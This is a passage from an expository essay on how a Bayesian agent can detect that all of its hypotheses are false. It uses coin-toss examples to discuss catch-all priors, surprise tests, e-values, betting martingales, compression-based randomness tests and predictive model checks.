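The two-coin agent can compute $M$, which is about $8.0\times 10^{-41}$ for its exact sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails. With $\tau=0.01$, the catch-all's posterior probability exceeds one half if $L$ is more than 99 times $M$, or about $8\times 10^{-39}$. But the agent has no $L$, so somebody has to make one up. Here are four ways to do that.

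| What the catch-all assumes | Probability of the exact sequence | Credence in the catch-all after 100 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and tails are equally probable on every toss | $7.9\times 10^{-31}$ | 0.99999999 |
| The coin has an unknown bias, with all values from 0 to 1 equally probable | $9.8\times 10^{-32}$ | 0.9999999 |
| The average of the two stated hypotheses | $8.0\times 10^{-41}$ | 0.01 |
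| Heads, tails and "something else" are equally probable on every toss | $1.9\times 10^{-48}$ | 0.0000000002 |

If the catch-all is a fair coin or a coin of unknown bias, the agent gives up its two hypotheses. The catch-all could also be an average of the stated hypotheses, an idea that, according to Romanovskiy, Michael Strevens raised and quickly dismissed. For this agent, averaging makes $L$ equal to $M$ whatever the data are, so the catch-all keeps its prior of 0.01 forever and the agent can never reject its hypotheses. The agent ends up surer of its false class than it was at the start if the catch-all allows for "something else", which looks like the most open-minded choice. This happens because nearly all of the catch-all's probability is on sequences that contain "something else" at least once, and the data never did.

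The size of the reserve matters much less than the choice of filling. If the agent had set aside one part in a million instead of one in a hundred, the fair-coin filling would still be favored by about 10,000 to one. The fillings in the table differ by a factor of more than $10^{17}$.

The filling doesn't have to be very good, though. A filling that gave the fair coin a millionth of its weight, and the rest to hypotheses that predicted the data badly, would still win by about 100 to one. So the remedy works if the filling contains a hypothesis that predicted the data reasonably well. But then someone must have thought of that hypothesis, or at least of a family that includes it, and the agent is just running Bayes' rule on a larger class.

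Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid making up values for $\tau$ and $L$ by leaving them as symbols. The posteriors of the stated hypotheses then contain unknowns too, but these cancel when one posterior is divided by another. The two-coin agent can still work out that 0.8 beats 0.9 by three trillion to one, but it knew that already. It learns nothing about the catch-all, whose posterior could be almost anything between zero and one. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that very low likelihoods for all the stated hypotheses may be reason enough to look for a new one, but they place that decision outside their model. Something other than Bayes' rule therefore has to reject the stated hypotheses.

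### Why a small prior is not a small correction

Gelman and Shalizi argue that a catch-all hypothesis can matter even if its prior is tiny. They write that even if someone could calculate the likelihood under "none of the above", including that hypothesis would in general have substantial effects on the posterior. They take the point from *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008), which illustrates it with an urn example.

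The urn holds $10^{15}$ balls, and coin flips have determined which of 26 theories describes its contents. On theory A, which has a prior of about 1/2, every ball is labeled "A" except one, which is labeled "Z". On theory B, which has a prior of about 1/4, every ball is labeled "B" except one, which is labeled "Z". The pattern continues, with the prior halving each time, until theory Z, which has a prior of about $1.5\times 10^{-8}$ and on which every ball is labeled "Z".

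Someone draws a ball, and it is a Z. Theories A to Y all gave this a probability of $10^{-15}$, so an agent that had left out theory Z as negligible would still give theory A a credence of about 1/2. If the agent includes theory Z, its credence in theory A falls to about $3\times 10^{-8}$. (Fitelson and Thomason print $3\times 10^{-7}$, apparently by mistake.) Leaving out less than $2\times 10^{-8}$ of the prior therefore makes the agent's credence in theory A too high by a factor of more than ten million.

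Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore very improbable theories only if some theory under consideration gave the data a reasonably high probability, or if all the ignored theories gave them a reasonably low one. They suspect that often in the history of science neither condition holds. The requirement of a reasonably high probability works better for a single surprising ball than for a long record, since even a true fair-coin hypothesis gives any particular sequence of 100 tosses a probability of only $2^{-100}$. For a long record, one has to multiply prior by likelihood for the ignored theories and compare the result with the same product for the theories one keeps, but nobody can calculate that product for a catch-all.

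An agent with bad hypotheses needs a large correction, but the size of the correction depends on a number that the agent doesn't have.

### Jaynes's revived hypotheses

In his textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes describes someone who tests items from a machine and thinks that either a third or a sixth of them are defective. Jaynes adds the hypothesis that the machine has malfunctioned badly and 99% are defective, with a prior of one in a million. If every item tested is defective, this hypothesis becomes the most probable after the eleventh. An agent can therefore include many far-fetched hypotheses with almost no downside, and extreme data will make one of them probable.

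The book's later section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* applies the idea to a reported test of telepathy. Gloria Stewart guessed correctly 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, when the number expected by chance was 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. The probability of that score by chance is roughly $10^{-139}$. If an agent's class contained only chance and a telepathy hypothesis that predicted her success rate, it would become nearly certain of telepathy, even from a prior of $10^{-100}$.

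Jaynes was not convinced, because deception and other ordinary explanations also predict a high score, and he considered them more plausible than telepathy to begin with. If a reader gives deception a prior of one in a thousand and telepathy one in a billion, and both predict the data equally well, deception stays a million times as probable as telepathy, however long the experiment runs. A higher score is further evidence only against chance, so it makes the reader more confident of deception.

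A cheat could have produced almost any score, so the deception hypothesis has some of the vagueness of a catch-all, but rough likelihoods are good enough when the data are this extreme. If the 30,000 or so scores above the chance level are all equally likely under deception, each has a probability of about $3\times 10^{-5}$, which is still enormous compared with $10^{-139}$. But Jaynes had to think of deception first, because data can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that the agent hasn't included.

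### Filling the catch-all with a broad mixture

An agent could try to fill the catch-all with so many hypotheses that one of them is bound to fit. The mixture of all biases is a small step in that direction, but it fails on the coin that repeats tails, tails, heads, heads. The agent concludes that the coin is fair and never notices the pattern.

The agent could widen the mixture to include coins whose chance of heads depends on the last two tosses. It can treat the chance of heads after each of the four possible pairs as unknown, with all values equally probable. Over 100 tosses of the repeating coin, the total surprise under this mixture is about 14 nats, compared with 69 under the fair-coin hypothesis. But this mixture can still predict badly if a coin's chance of heads depends on more than the last two tosses.

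Statisticians have developed much more flexible mixtures, called nonparametric mixtures. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal mixture, which is about as broad as a mixture can be. It includes every hypothesis that a computer program can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The bound from Massari's argument applies to this mixture too, so its extra surprise over any hypothesis in it is at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's weight. If the truth is computable, an agent with this mixture never needs a "none of the above" hypothesis.

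This is a very strong guarantee, but the mixture still covers only a definite class of hypotheses, and the truth may be outside it. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. A hypothesis that needs a program 1,000 bits long has a weight of around $2^{-1000}$, so the bound allows almost 700 nats of extra surprise, and the agent may run out of data before the bound helps. No program can compute the universal mixture exactly, so any real agent has to use an approximation, which leaves hypotheses out. Gelman and Shalizi see no hope of ever including all the distributions that might be correct, let alone of computing the posterior if we did.

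### De Canson's defence

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks philosophers have given up on catch-alls too easily. As she reconstructs their reasoning, nobody knows the content of a catch-all, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, and therefore nobody can assign it a probability.

Her main reply is that we can know useful things about a proposition without knowing its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has thought of only two possibilities, a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories have been overturned can be confident that today's theories will be too, without any idea what will replace them. Knowing the content also doesn't guarantee that we can assign a probability. The recipient knows what novels and poems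 are, but may have no idea which of them a particular giver would choose.

De Canson seems right that catch-alls are not inherently defective. But her examples are mostly about the probability that none of the stated hypotheses is true, and Salmon's complaint was about the likelihood. (When she quotes his phrase, she replaces "likelihood" with "probability" in brackets.) Even if a pessimistic two-coin agent raised its catch-all prior from 0.01 to 0.9, it would still need to know whether $L$ is above or below $9\times 10^{-42}$.

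Sometimes an agent does know the catch-all's likelihood. Romanovskiy takes an example from Sherrilyn Roush, in which the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is that she is not pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false positive rate. The two-coin agent would be in a similar position if it knew what other coins its supplier sells. De Canson allows that catch-alls might still tend to be harder to handle than other propositions. This doesn't undermine her argument, because she is only answering a claim about all catch-alls. But even a tendency is a problem for an agent that relies on Bayes' rule to reject its class.

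### Does every agent need a catch-all?

Romanovskiy argues that an agent can sometimes do without a catch-all hypothesis. He considers an argument from Strevens that it can't. According to this argument, an agent with no catch-all is certain that one of its stated hypotheses is true, so it should be willing to take a bet that costs it everything it owns if all those hypotheses are false and pays nothing otherwise. Romanovskiy replies that the offer itself makes the agent aware that they might all be false. The agent can then add a catch-all and refuse the bet.

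He also answers an earlier argument of de Canson's, that nobody should be certain of something that only observation can settle until they have observed it. He replies that a credence of one can be a working assumption for a particular investigation, which the agent drops when it thinks of something new. Shimony had a similar view, in which investigators set up a range of possibilities for each investigation and calculate probabilities within it.

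This is a reasonable description of how people work, but Romanovskiy's reply to the betting argument only covers bets that mention the catch-all. Suppose someone offers the two-coin agent a bet before every toss that wins 1 on heads and loses 3 on tails. If the agent is sure that the probability of heads is 0.8, it expects to gain 0.2 per toss, so it accepts. If the coin is in fact fair, it loses 1 per toss on average. The offer gives the agent no reason to suspect that the coin is fair, and its mounting losses give it one only if it can judge them by something other than comparing 0.8 with 0.9.

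## Testing a hypothesis without believing an alternative

The two-coin agent can judge its losses without a rival hypothesis. Before the first toss, the 0.8 hypothesis implies how much surprise to expect from 100 tosses, and the agent can compare that figure with the surprise it observes. It can also bet against the hypothesis. This requires a rival forecast, but nobody has to believe the forecast or give it a prior.

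### Actual and expected surprise

Arbital's term for a hypothesis that fails this comparison is "strictly confused". For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the expected surprise per toss and its variance are

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),\qquad V=p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Under the 0.8 hypothesis, the surprise is 0.22 nats for a head and 1.61 for a tail. The expected average is 0.50 nats per toss, so the agent should expect a total of 50.0 nats from 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The actual total was 91.6 nats, which is 7.5 standard deviations too high. Under the 0.9 hypothesis, the agent should expect 32.5 nats with a standard deviation of 6.6, but the actual total was 120.4, which is 13 standard deviations too high. The agent can therefore tell that both its hypotheses have failed, even if it has never considered that the coin might be fair.

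It matters that the average is over surprises, not probabilities. If the 0.8 hypothesis is true, the average probability of the observed sequence is about $2\times10^{-17}$, but a typical sequence, with 80 heads, has a probability of only $2\times10^{-22}$. A few sequences with nearly all heads raise the average. For this reason, a commenter on the Arbital page suggests the name "unexpected surprise" and defines it using the average surprise, which information theorists call entropy.

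Arbital's definition covers only predictions that turn out worse than expected. If the coin had landed heads 100 times in a row, the surprise under the 0.8 hypothesis would have been 22.3 nats, five standard deviations below the expected figure. The hypothesis would have predicted better than expected, but nobody would believe it, because a coin with an 80% chance of heads lands all heads in only about two of every ten billion runs of 100 flips. A careful agent should therefore worry about large deviations in either direction.

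### A pattern that is never surprising

This test fails on the coin that repeats tails, tails, heads, heads. Every sequence of 100 tosses is equally surprising under the fair-coin hypothesis, so the standard deviation of the surprise is zero and no sequence can be more surprising than expected. As with the run of 100 heads, the hypothesis can be faulted only by comparing it with a better one.

Other coins have the same problem. If a coin repeats four heads and a tail forever, the surprise under the 0.8 hypothesis after 100 tosses is 50.0 nats, the expected amount. For a fixed number of tosses, the surprise depends only on how many were tails, so the test is equivalent to counting heads. Fifty heads is also 7.5 standard deviations below the expected number.

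Testing the average over all biases does not help either. Under that mixture, the expected surprise of 100 tosses is about 52 nats, with a standard deviation of about 18. The repeating coin causes a surprise of 71.4 nats, which is the largest that any sequence of 100 tosses can cause under this mixture but only about one standard deviation above the expected value.

The agent could look at some other feature of the tosses. In the repeating sequence, no toss matches the one two places before it, and the probability of this happening over 98 comparisons with a fair coin is $2^{-98}$. But somebody has to think of the feature, preferably before seeing the data. Arbital describes an imaginary critic who looks at nine tosses, THHTTTHTT, and points out that they form a four-letter palindrome followed by a five-letter one. This happens only one time in 16 with a fair coin, but the critic could have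 found something equally odd in almost any nine tosses.

### The objection from the likelihood principle

The expected surprise is an average over possible sequences, most of which didn't happen. According to the likelihood principle, the sequences that didn't happen have no bearing on the evidence, so anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to reject the test.

The same tosses, with the same likelihood, can be far too surprising or not nearly surprising enough, depending on when the agent planned to stop. Here it planned 100 tosses, and the result was far too surprising. Suppose instead that it had planned to stop at the 50th tail, and that this tail came on toss 100. If the 0.8 hypothesis were true, the agent would have expected to need 250 tosses and get 125 nats of surprise. It got 91.6, which is 4.7 standard deviations too few.

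The problem arises partly because the agent compares totals. If it instead subtracts 0.50 nats for every toss it actually sees, the excess is 41.6 nats under both plans. But how improbable that excess is still depends on the plan, since it is 7.5 standard deviations under the first and 4.7 under the second.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells a well-known story of John Pratt's that makes the dependence look absurd. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician analyzes them. He then notices that her voltmeter can't read above 10, and tells her that his p-value is wrong. She replies that she would have switched to a better meter if any reading had gone that high, so he withdraws the complaint. The next day she discovers that the better meter was broken, and he tells her the analysis has to be redone, even though none of this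 affected the readings.

One reply draws on Fletcher's point that the principle presupposes a model that fits. The likelihoods of the observed tosses may well be all the agent needs to compare 0.8 with 0.9. But here the agent is deciding whether to keep comparing them, and a single hypothesis bears on that question only through what it leads the agent to expect. The commenter on Arbital is blunter. He calls the test "extra-Bayesian", sees nothing wrong with that, and thinks its users should admit it.

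Both replies seem right, but in practice an agent may watch a coin without a plan for when to stop, and then it can't work out how improbable the excess is.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Suppose a gambler pays one unit for a ticket before seeing the data. The ticket pays an amount $E(x)\ge 0$ that depends on the data $x$, and she has chosen the payoffs so that, if the hypothesis $p$ is true, she can't expect to make money:

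$$\sum_x p(x)\,E(x)\le 1$$

Statisticians call the amount that the ticket pays an e-value. If it pays 1,000, then either the hypothesis is false or the gambler was very lucky. A short argument known as Markov's inequality puts a limit on how often she can be that lucky. Take any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and count only the outcomes on which the ticket pays at least $1/\alpha$:

$$1\;\ge\;\sum_x p(x)E(x)\;\ge\sum_{x:\,E(x)\ge 1/\alpha}p(x)E(x)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\!\left(E\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

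Hence $P(E\ge 1/\alpha)\le\alpha$. If the hypothesis is true, a ticket pays 1,000 or more at most one time in a thousand.

The easiest way to design a ticket is to take any rival distribution $r$ and let the ticket pay the likelihood ratio, $E(x)=r(x)/p(x)$. If $p$ is true, the expected payoff is $\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)/p(x)$, which is at most one because the rival's probabilities sum to one. The rival doesn't have to be true, or even plausible. Other designs can't do better, since the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that every e-value against a single hypothesis either is a likelihood ratio or never pays more than some likelihood ratio does.

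Arbital's six tosses, HHHHHT, make a small example. Take as the rival a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally probable. It gives this sequence the probability

$$\int_0^1 b^5(1-b)\,db=\frac16-\frac17=\frac1{42}$$

The six tosses have probability 1/42 under the alternative (Arbital prints 1/30) and 1/64 under a fair coin, so a ticket against the fair coin pays 64/42, or about 1.5. The p-value was 0.11 or 0.03 depending on the experimenter's plan, but the ticket pays 1.5 under both plans.

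The same rival gives the two-coin agent's 100 tosses a probability of $9.8\times10^{-32}$, so a ticket pays about $6\times10^8$ against the agent's 0.8 hypothesis and $2\times10^{21}$ against its 0.9 hypothesis.

The surprise test can be written as a ticket. Under the 0.8 hypothesis, a surprise of 91.6 nats or more means 50 heads or fewer, which has a probability of about $2\times10^{-11}$. A gambler who had bet her whole unit on that event would have won about $5\times10^{10}$ units. But she would have had to name the event in advance, and she would have lost everything if there had been 51 heads.

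### Checking after every toss

The gambler can also bet one toss at a time. Suppose she forecasts heads with probability $r$, and heads has probability $p$ under the hypothesis she is betting against. Heads multiplies her capital by $r/p$ and tails multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-p)$. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is $p\cdot\frac{r}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-p}=1$, so every bet is fair. She may change $r$ before each toss based on the earlier results.

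If she always forecasts 1/2 against the 0.8 hypothesis, each head multiplies her capital by 0.625 and each tail by 2.5. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.56, so 50 of each turn one unit into about $5\times10^9$. She can also bet using the rival with unknown bias, which gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. She would then end up with about an eighth as much as a gambler who knew from the start that the coin was fair, because her forecasts depend on estimating the bias from the tosses so far.

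A test martingale is the capital of such a gambler: it starts at one, never goes below zero, and stays the same on average if the hypothesis is true. Write $K_t$ for the capital after $t$ tosses. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that if the hypothesis is true,

$$P\!\left(K_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

This is much stronger than Markov's inequality, because it covers every moment the agent might look. A gambler who stops betting as soon as she reaches $1/\alpha$ is still playing a fair game, so her expected capital at any later time is at most one. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that she has reached $1/\alpha$ by that time, however late it is.

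The agent can check the capital after every toss and stop whenever it wants, or never, without planning in advance. After 10 heads and 10 tails, betting on the rival with unknown bias against the 0.8 hypothesis has turned one unit into 23, which is above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. After all 100 tosses, the capital is $6\times10^8$. If the coin really had an 80% chance of heads, the probability of the capital ever reaching that amount would be at most 1.6 in a billion.

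This freedom makes the bound weaker. With a fixed plan of 100 tosses, the p-value for the number of heads is about 80 times smaller than the bound. But without a fixed plan, tests based on p-values can reject a true hypothesis much more often than their nominal error rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of up to 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested each run for fairness at a nominal error rate of 5%. An ordinary test applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5% of runs, and a running bet did so in 3.1%.

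The same applies to whole studies. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, which encourages the boss to pay for 30 more patients. Standard methods for combining p-values don't work here, because they assume that the second batch would be collected whatever the first one showed. E-values from the two batches can still be multiplied. The gambler bets her winnings from the first batch on the second, and the bet stays fair even if the first result prompted the second batch. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) uses this property to test models that assume as little as possible beyond a few known averages.

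Ville's inequality lets the agent reject a hypothesis once her capital has passed the threshold, even if she later loses the money. But the highest capital she has reached is not a fair payoff, because nobody can arrange to stop betting exactly at the peak. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) treats the current capital as a measure of the changing evidence, and shows how to shrink the highest capital so far so that it no longer exaggerates the evidence.

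Betting fits the likelihood principle better than the surprise test does, though not completely. Once the gambler has chosen a rival hypothesis, the payoff depends only on the probabilities of the tosses that happened, so someone who doesn't care about error rates can read it as an ordinary likelihood ratio. But the guarantee that a bet against a true hypothesis will rarely win 1,000 units concerns tosses that might have happened. Chugg and colleagues also admit that two analysts with different rival hypotheses will report different amounts of evidence from the same data.

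### Testing the whole class at once

A large payoff against 0.8 shows only that 0.8 is a bad hypothesis. The agent wants to know whether the class contains a good one. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, give a simple way to test the whole class, which is to divide by the likelihood of its best member:

$$E(x)=\frac{r(x)}{\max_h P(x\mid h)}$$

If some member $h^*$ is true, the best member's likelihood is at least as large as that of $h^*$. The payoff therefore never exceeds that of a fair bet against $h^*$, so its expected value is at most one. The agent doesn't need to know which member is true. In the coin example the best member is 0.8, so the e-value against the whole class is $6\times10^8$, and the agent should give up both hypotheses.

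The gambler can fit the rival to data, as long as she doesn't bet on the tosses she used to fit it. Suppose she estimates the bias from the first 50 tosses, finds 25 heads, and bets on a bias of 0.5 for the other 50. If those also contain 25 heads, she wins about 70,000. If she had instead picked the best-fitting bias after seeing all the tosses and then claimed a payoff against a fair coin, she could never have lost money, because the best-fitting bias always fits at least as well as the fair coin. The bet would then be unfair, and her payoff would not be evidence against the fair coin.

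Wasserman and colleagues developed the method for classes where the usual theory fails, such as mixtures of bell curves, for which nobody had found a simple test with a guaranteed error rate. Their threshold of $1/\alpha$ is the same for every class and every sample size, and it is often too cautious. When they estimated many averages at once from well-behaved data, the region of hypotheses their method failed to reject was roughly twice as wide as the classical one. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) notes that it is not obvious whether the test can compete with others at detecting false hypotheses. According to Chugg and colleagues, if there is only one rival, another e-value is always at least as large as the one this method uses, but in general the other e-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

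The best member's likelihood can also be hard to find, because for some models nobody can compute the likelihood of even one member. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) handles models whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. For each real observation, the analyst simulates, say, 99 others, so that the real one is interchangeable with them if the model is true. She then scores all 100 with any non-negative formula, and the ticket pays 100 times the real observation's share of the total score. If the model is true, that share is 1/100 on average, so the bet is fair.

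The agent makes up $r(x)$ just as it had to make up the catch-all's likelihood $L$, but it compares $r(x)$ with the best likelihood instead of the average likelihood, $M$. Of the four fillings for the catch-all, the fair coin would have turned the gambler's one unit into about $5\times10^9$, and the unknown bias would have turned it into about $6\times10^8$. The average of the two stated hypotheses would have left her with half a unit, and the filling that allowed for "something else" with about $10^{-8}$.

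The bad fillings do much less harm in a bet than under Bayes' rule, where the "something else" filling made the agent more confident in its false class. If a gambler loses her stake, that only shows that she bet badly. As Chugg and colleagues point out, a ticket that pays one unit whatever happens is also an e-value, and its failure to make money is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. *E-values* (2019) explains that an average of e-values is also an e-value, so the gambler can protect herself by splitting her stake. With a quarter of a unit on each of the four fillings, she would have won more than a billion units.

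Dividing by the average $M$ instead of the best likelihood tests the agent's overall forecasts, which depend on its prior as well as its class. If a member with prior $P(h)$ is true, such a bet may pay as much as $1/P(h)$ on average. For the two-coin agent this is only 2, which hardly matters when the payoff is in the hundreds of millions. It matters a lot in a very large class, where the true member may have a tiny prior.

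### Betting on the repeating coin

Betting can detect the coin that the surprise test missed. Suppose each hypothesis in the class says that the tosses are independent and have a particular bias, with one hypothesis for every possible bias, but the actual coin keeps repeating the pattern tails, tails, heads, heads.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing exchangeability* that nobody can make money here by playing one game that is fair against every bias. On a single toss, for example, a ticket that is fair for every bias can pay at most one unit on heads, because the coin might almost always land heads, and at most one unit on tails, because it might almost always land tails. So the gambler must play a separate game against each bias and report the smallest of her balances, which is the same as dividing by the likelihood of the best-fitting bias.

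Their main rival is a mixture of coins whose chance of heads depends on the previous toss. It works well against many patterns but, as they show, a gambler who bets with it loses almost everything on this one. The repeating coin lands heads half the time after either a head or a tail, so knowing the previous toss doesn't help. After 100 tosses their gambler has about 0.013 units left.

A gambler who looks back two tosses does far better. Suppose she forecasts that each toss will be the opposite of the one two places earlier, and learns how far to trust this rule. She gives each of the first two tosses probability 1/2. After that she forecasts the opposite outcome with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, as the rule keeps succeeding. Over the remaining 98 tosses these probabilities multiply to 1/99, so she gives the whole sequence a probability of $\frac14\times\frac1{99}=\frac1{396}$.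 The best independent coin for 50 heads in 100 tosses is the fair one, which gives the sequence $2^{-100}$. She wins

$$\frac{2^{100}}{396}\approx 3\times10^{27}$$

which rejects every independent coin at once.

She was lucky to think of that rule, but a less specific rival would also have worked. The earlier mixture of coins whose chance of heads depends on the last two tosses would have won her about $7\times10^{23}$. She doesn't need to know how far back to look. She can spread her stake, as Ramdas and colleagues do, over gamblers who look back one toss, two tosses, three tosses and so on, giving about 61% to the first, 15% to the second and 7% to the third. This shrinks the second gambler's winnings by a factor of less than seven, which still leaves her with about $10^{23}$.

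Scientists can use the same idea to check a physical model. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) fits models based on differential equations to measurements, then bets on the residuals, which are the differences between the model's predictions and the measurements. Several "experts" bet on different kinds of structure in the residuals. If the model is wrong in a way that produces one of these structures, the wealth of the expert betting on it keeps growing and eventually pushes the combined wealth past the threshold.

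### Data compression and randomness deficiency

Anyone who can predict a sequence well can also compress it. The gambler who gave the repeating sequence a probability of 1/396 could use her forecasts to record it in about 9 bits instead of 100. Conversely, if a code gives each sequence a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then a codeword of $L$ bits acts like a probability of $2^{-L}$, because Kraft's inequality guarantees that these numbers add up to at most one. So any compression program can be used as a rival, and betting with its probabilities against a fair coin wins $2^{n-L}$ units when it compresses $n$ tosses into $L$ bits.

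Chugg and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Ryabko and Monarev, who in 2005 compressed the output of standard random number generators with ordinary software such as zip. The files shrank substantially, so the bits were not random. Every bit saved doubles the gambler's money, so saving 40 bits gives an e-value of about a trillion. Nobody would suggest that the bits came from whatever strange distribution zip corresponds to, and the test uses that rival purely as a tool for finding structure.

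The best imaginable compression program would replace a sequence with the shortest computer program that prints it. The length of that program in bits is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, and the number of bits it saves compared with the hypothesis is the sequence's randomness deficiency:

$$\delta(x\mid h)=-\log_2 P(x\mid h)-K(x)$$

The first term is the surprise in bits. If no program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality applies again, so $2^{\delta}$ is an e-value, and if the hypothesis is true, the deficiency is $k$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$. The two-coin agent's 100 tosses have a surprise of 132 bits under the 0.8 hypothesis. If they have no pattern, the shortest program that prints them is roughly 100 bits long, so the deficiency is roughly 32 bits. This makes $2^{\delta}$ about $4\times10^9$, nearly as many units as the bet on a fair coin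 won.

Deficiency also explains the blind spot of the surprise test, which compares the actual surprise with its average. For the repeating coin under the fair-coin hypothesis, the two are equal. Deficiency compares the surprise with the length of the shortest description, and a very short program can print tails, tails, heads, heads over and over. (With only 100 tosses, the exact figure depends on the programming language, but the deficiency grows by almost one bit with every further toss.)

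No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. An agent that searches for shorter programs may discover that a sequence is far from random, but it can't be sure that there is no pattern, however long it searches without finding one. A practical test therefore uses a limited set of compressors or forecasters, and misses any pattern that none of them can detect.

### Failures that a bet cannot detect

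How fast the gambler's money grows depends on how close her rival is to the truth. Her capital is a likelihood ratio, so it follows the same rule as the posterior odds: she makes money in the long run only if her rival has a smaller divergence from the truth than the hypothesis she is betting against. In an example in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the rival says 80%, and the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. That hypothesis is false, but the rival is much further from the truth, so after 100 typical tosses she has about $2\times10^{-7}$ units left. Even a gambler who knew the true figure was 55% would typically need about 600 tosses to multiply her money by 20, because the coin is so nearly fair.

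The test arguably still relies on an alternative, though a much weaker kind than Bayes' rule requires. Chugg and colleagues grant that every e-value has an implicit alternative, and supporters of the likelihood principle such as Anthony Edwards and Richard Royall have denied that there can be evidence against a hypothesis taken by itself. But the test's alternative needs no prior, it can be a compression program, and if it turns out to be useless the agent is no worse off than before. Somebody still has to supply a forecaster that picks up at least part of what the hypotheses miss.

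Sometimes every hypothesis is false but the agent can't detect this using any alternative. Suppose the class contains only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, the coin is fair, and the agent sees one toss. A ticket that pays $a$ on heads and $b$ on tails has to satisfy $0.2a+0.8b\le1$ and $0.8a+0.2b\le1$. Averaging these gives $\frac{a+b}{2}\le1$, so the ticket can't make money on average on a fair coin either. This is because a single toss of a fair coin has the same distribution as a single toss of a coin picked at random from the two. With two tosses, the chance that the results differ is 0.32 under both hypotheses and 0.5 for a fair coin. A ticket that pays 3.125 units when they differ therefore has an expected payoff of 1 under both hypotheses and about 1.56 if the coin is fair.

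Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, prove in general that, for a finite class of hypotheses, a bet whose money can be expected to grow exists exactly when the truth is not a mixture of the hypotheses. Ramdas and colleagues give an example where more data can't help. If only the first toss comes from a coin with a different bias, the independent-coin hypotheses are all false, but only that toss could have shown it, and it can't be repeated.

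A class can also be so large that no data count against it. An agent could have one hypothesis for every possible sequence of 100 tosses, each giving its own sequence probability one. Whatever happens, the best hypothesis has a likelihood of one, so no bet against the class pays more than one unit. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the agent also learns nothing useful. After 99 tosses, two hypotheses remain, one predicting heads and the other tails, and they are equally probable. The agent's overall forecasts are always those of a fair coin, so on the repeating coin the gambler could still win $3\times10^{27}$ by betting against the forecasts instead of the class. This would show that the agent spread its prior badly, even though one of its hypotheses predicted every toss.

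## Predictive checks of a fitted model

A statistician can check a model without the rival forecast that a gambler needs to bet against a hypothesis. The check requires only a feature of the data that the model ought to reproduce. Gelman and Shalizi explain the reasoning by comparing a model to a story about how the data could have arisen. Once fitted, the model should generate fake data that look like the real data. If the fake data differ from the real data in some important way, something in the model is wrong.

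### How a check works

The agent first chooses a feature $T$, which can be any number calculated from the data, such as the number of heads. It then picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, uses that hypothesis to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and calculates $T$ for the simulated data. It repeats everything after the choice of $T$ thousands of times, then checks where the real value of $T$ falls among the simulated ones.

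Suppose the two-coin agent does this after its 50 heads in 100 tosses, with the number of heads as $T$. It picks the 0.8 hypothesis practically every time, so the simulated counts cluster around 80, and the lowest of 10,000 is typically around 64, well above the real count of 50. The agent can see that its beliefs don't produce data like these, even though it still hasn't thought of a fair coin.

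The agent can pick hypotheses using its credences from before or after it saw the data. George Box proposed the first version, the prior predictive check, in 1980. It simulates data $x^{\text{rep}}$ from

$$P(x^{\text{rep}})=\sum_h P(h)\,P(x^{\text{rep}}\mid h)$$

Donald Rubin proposed the second, the posterior predictive check, in 1984, although Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, trace it back to Irwin Guttman in 1967. It uses the posterior instead:

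$$P(x^{\text{rep}}\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(x^{\text{rep}}\mid h)$$

For infinite classes, integrals replace the sums. In both versions, the p-value is the probability that $T(x^{\text{rep}})$ is at least as large as $T(x)$. In 1996 Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the posterior version to features that depend on the hypothesis as well as the data, such as the average squared distance between the data and the value the hypothesis predicts.

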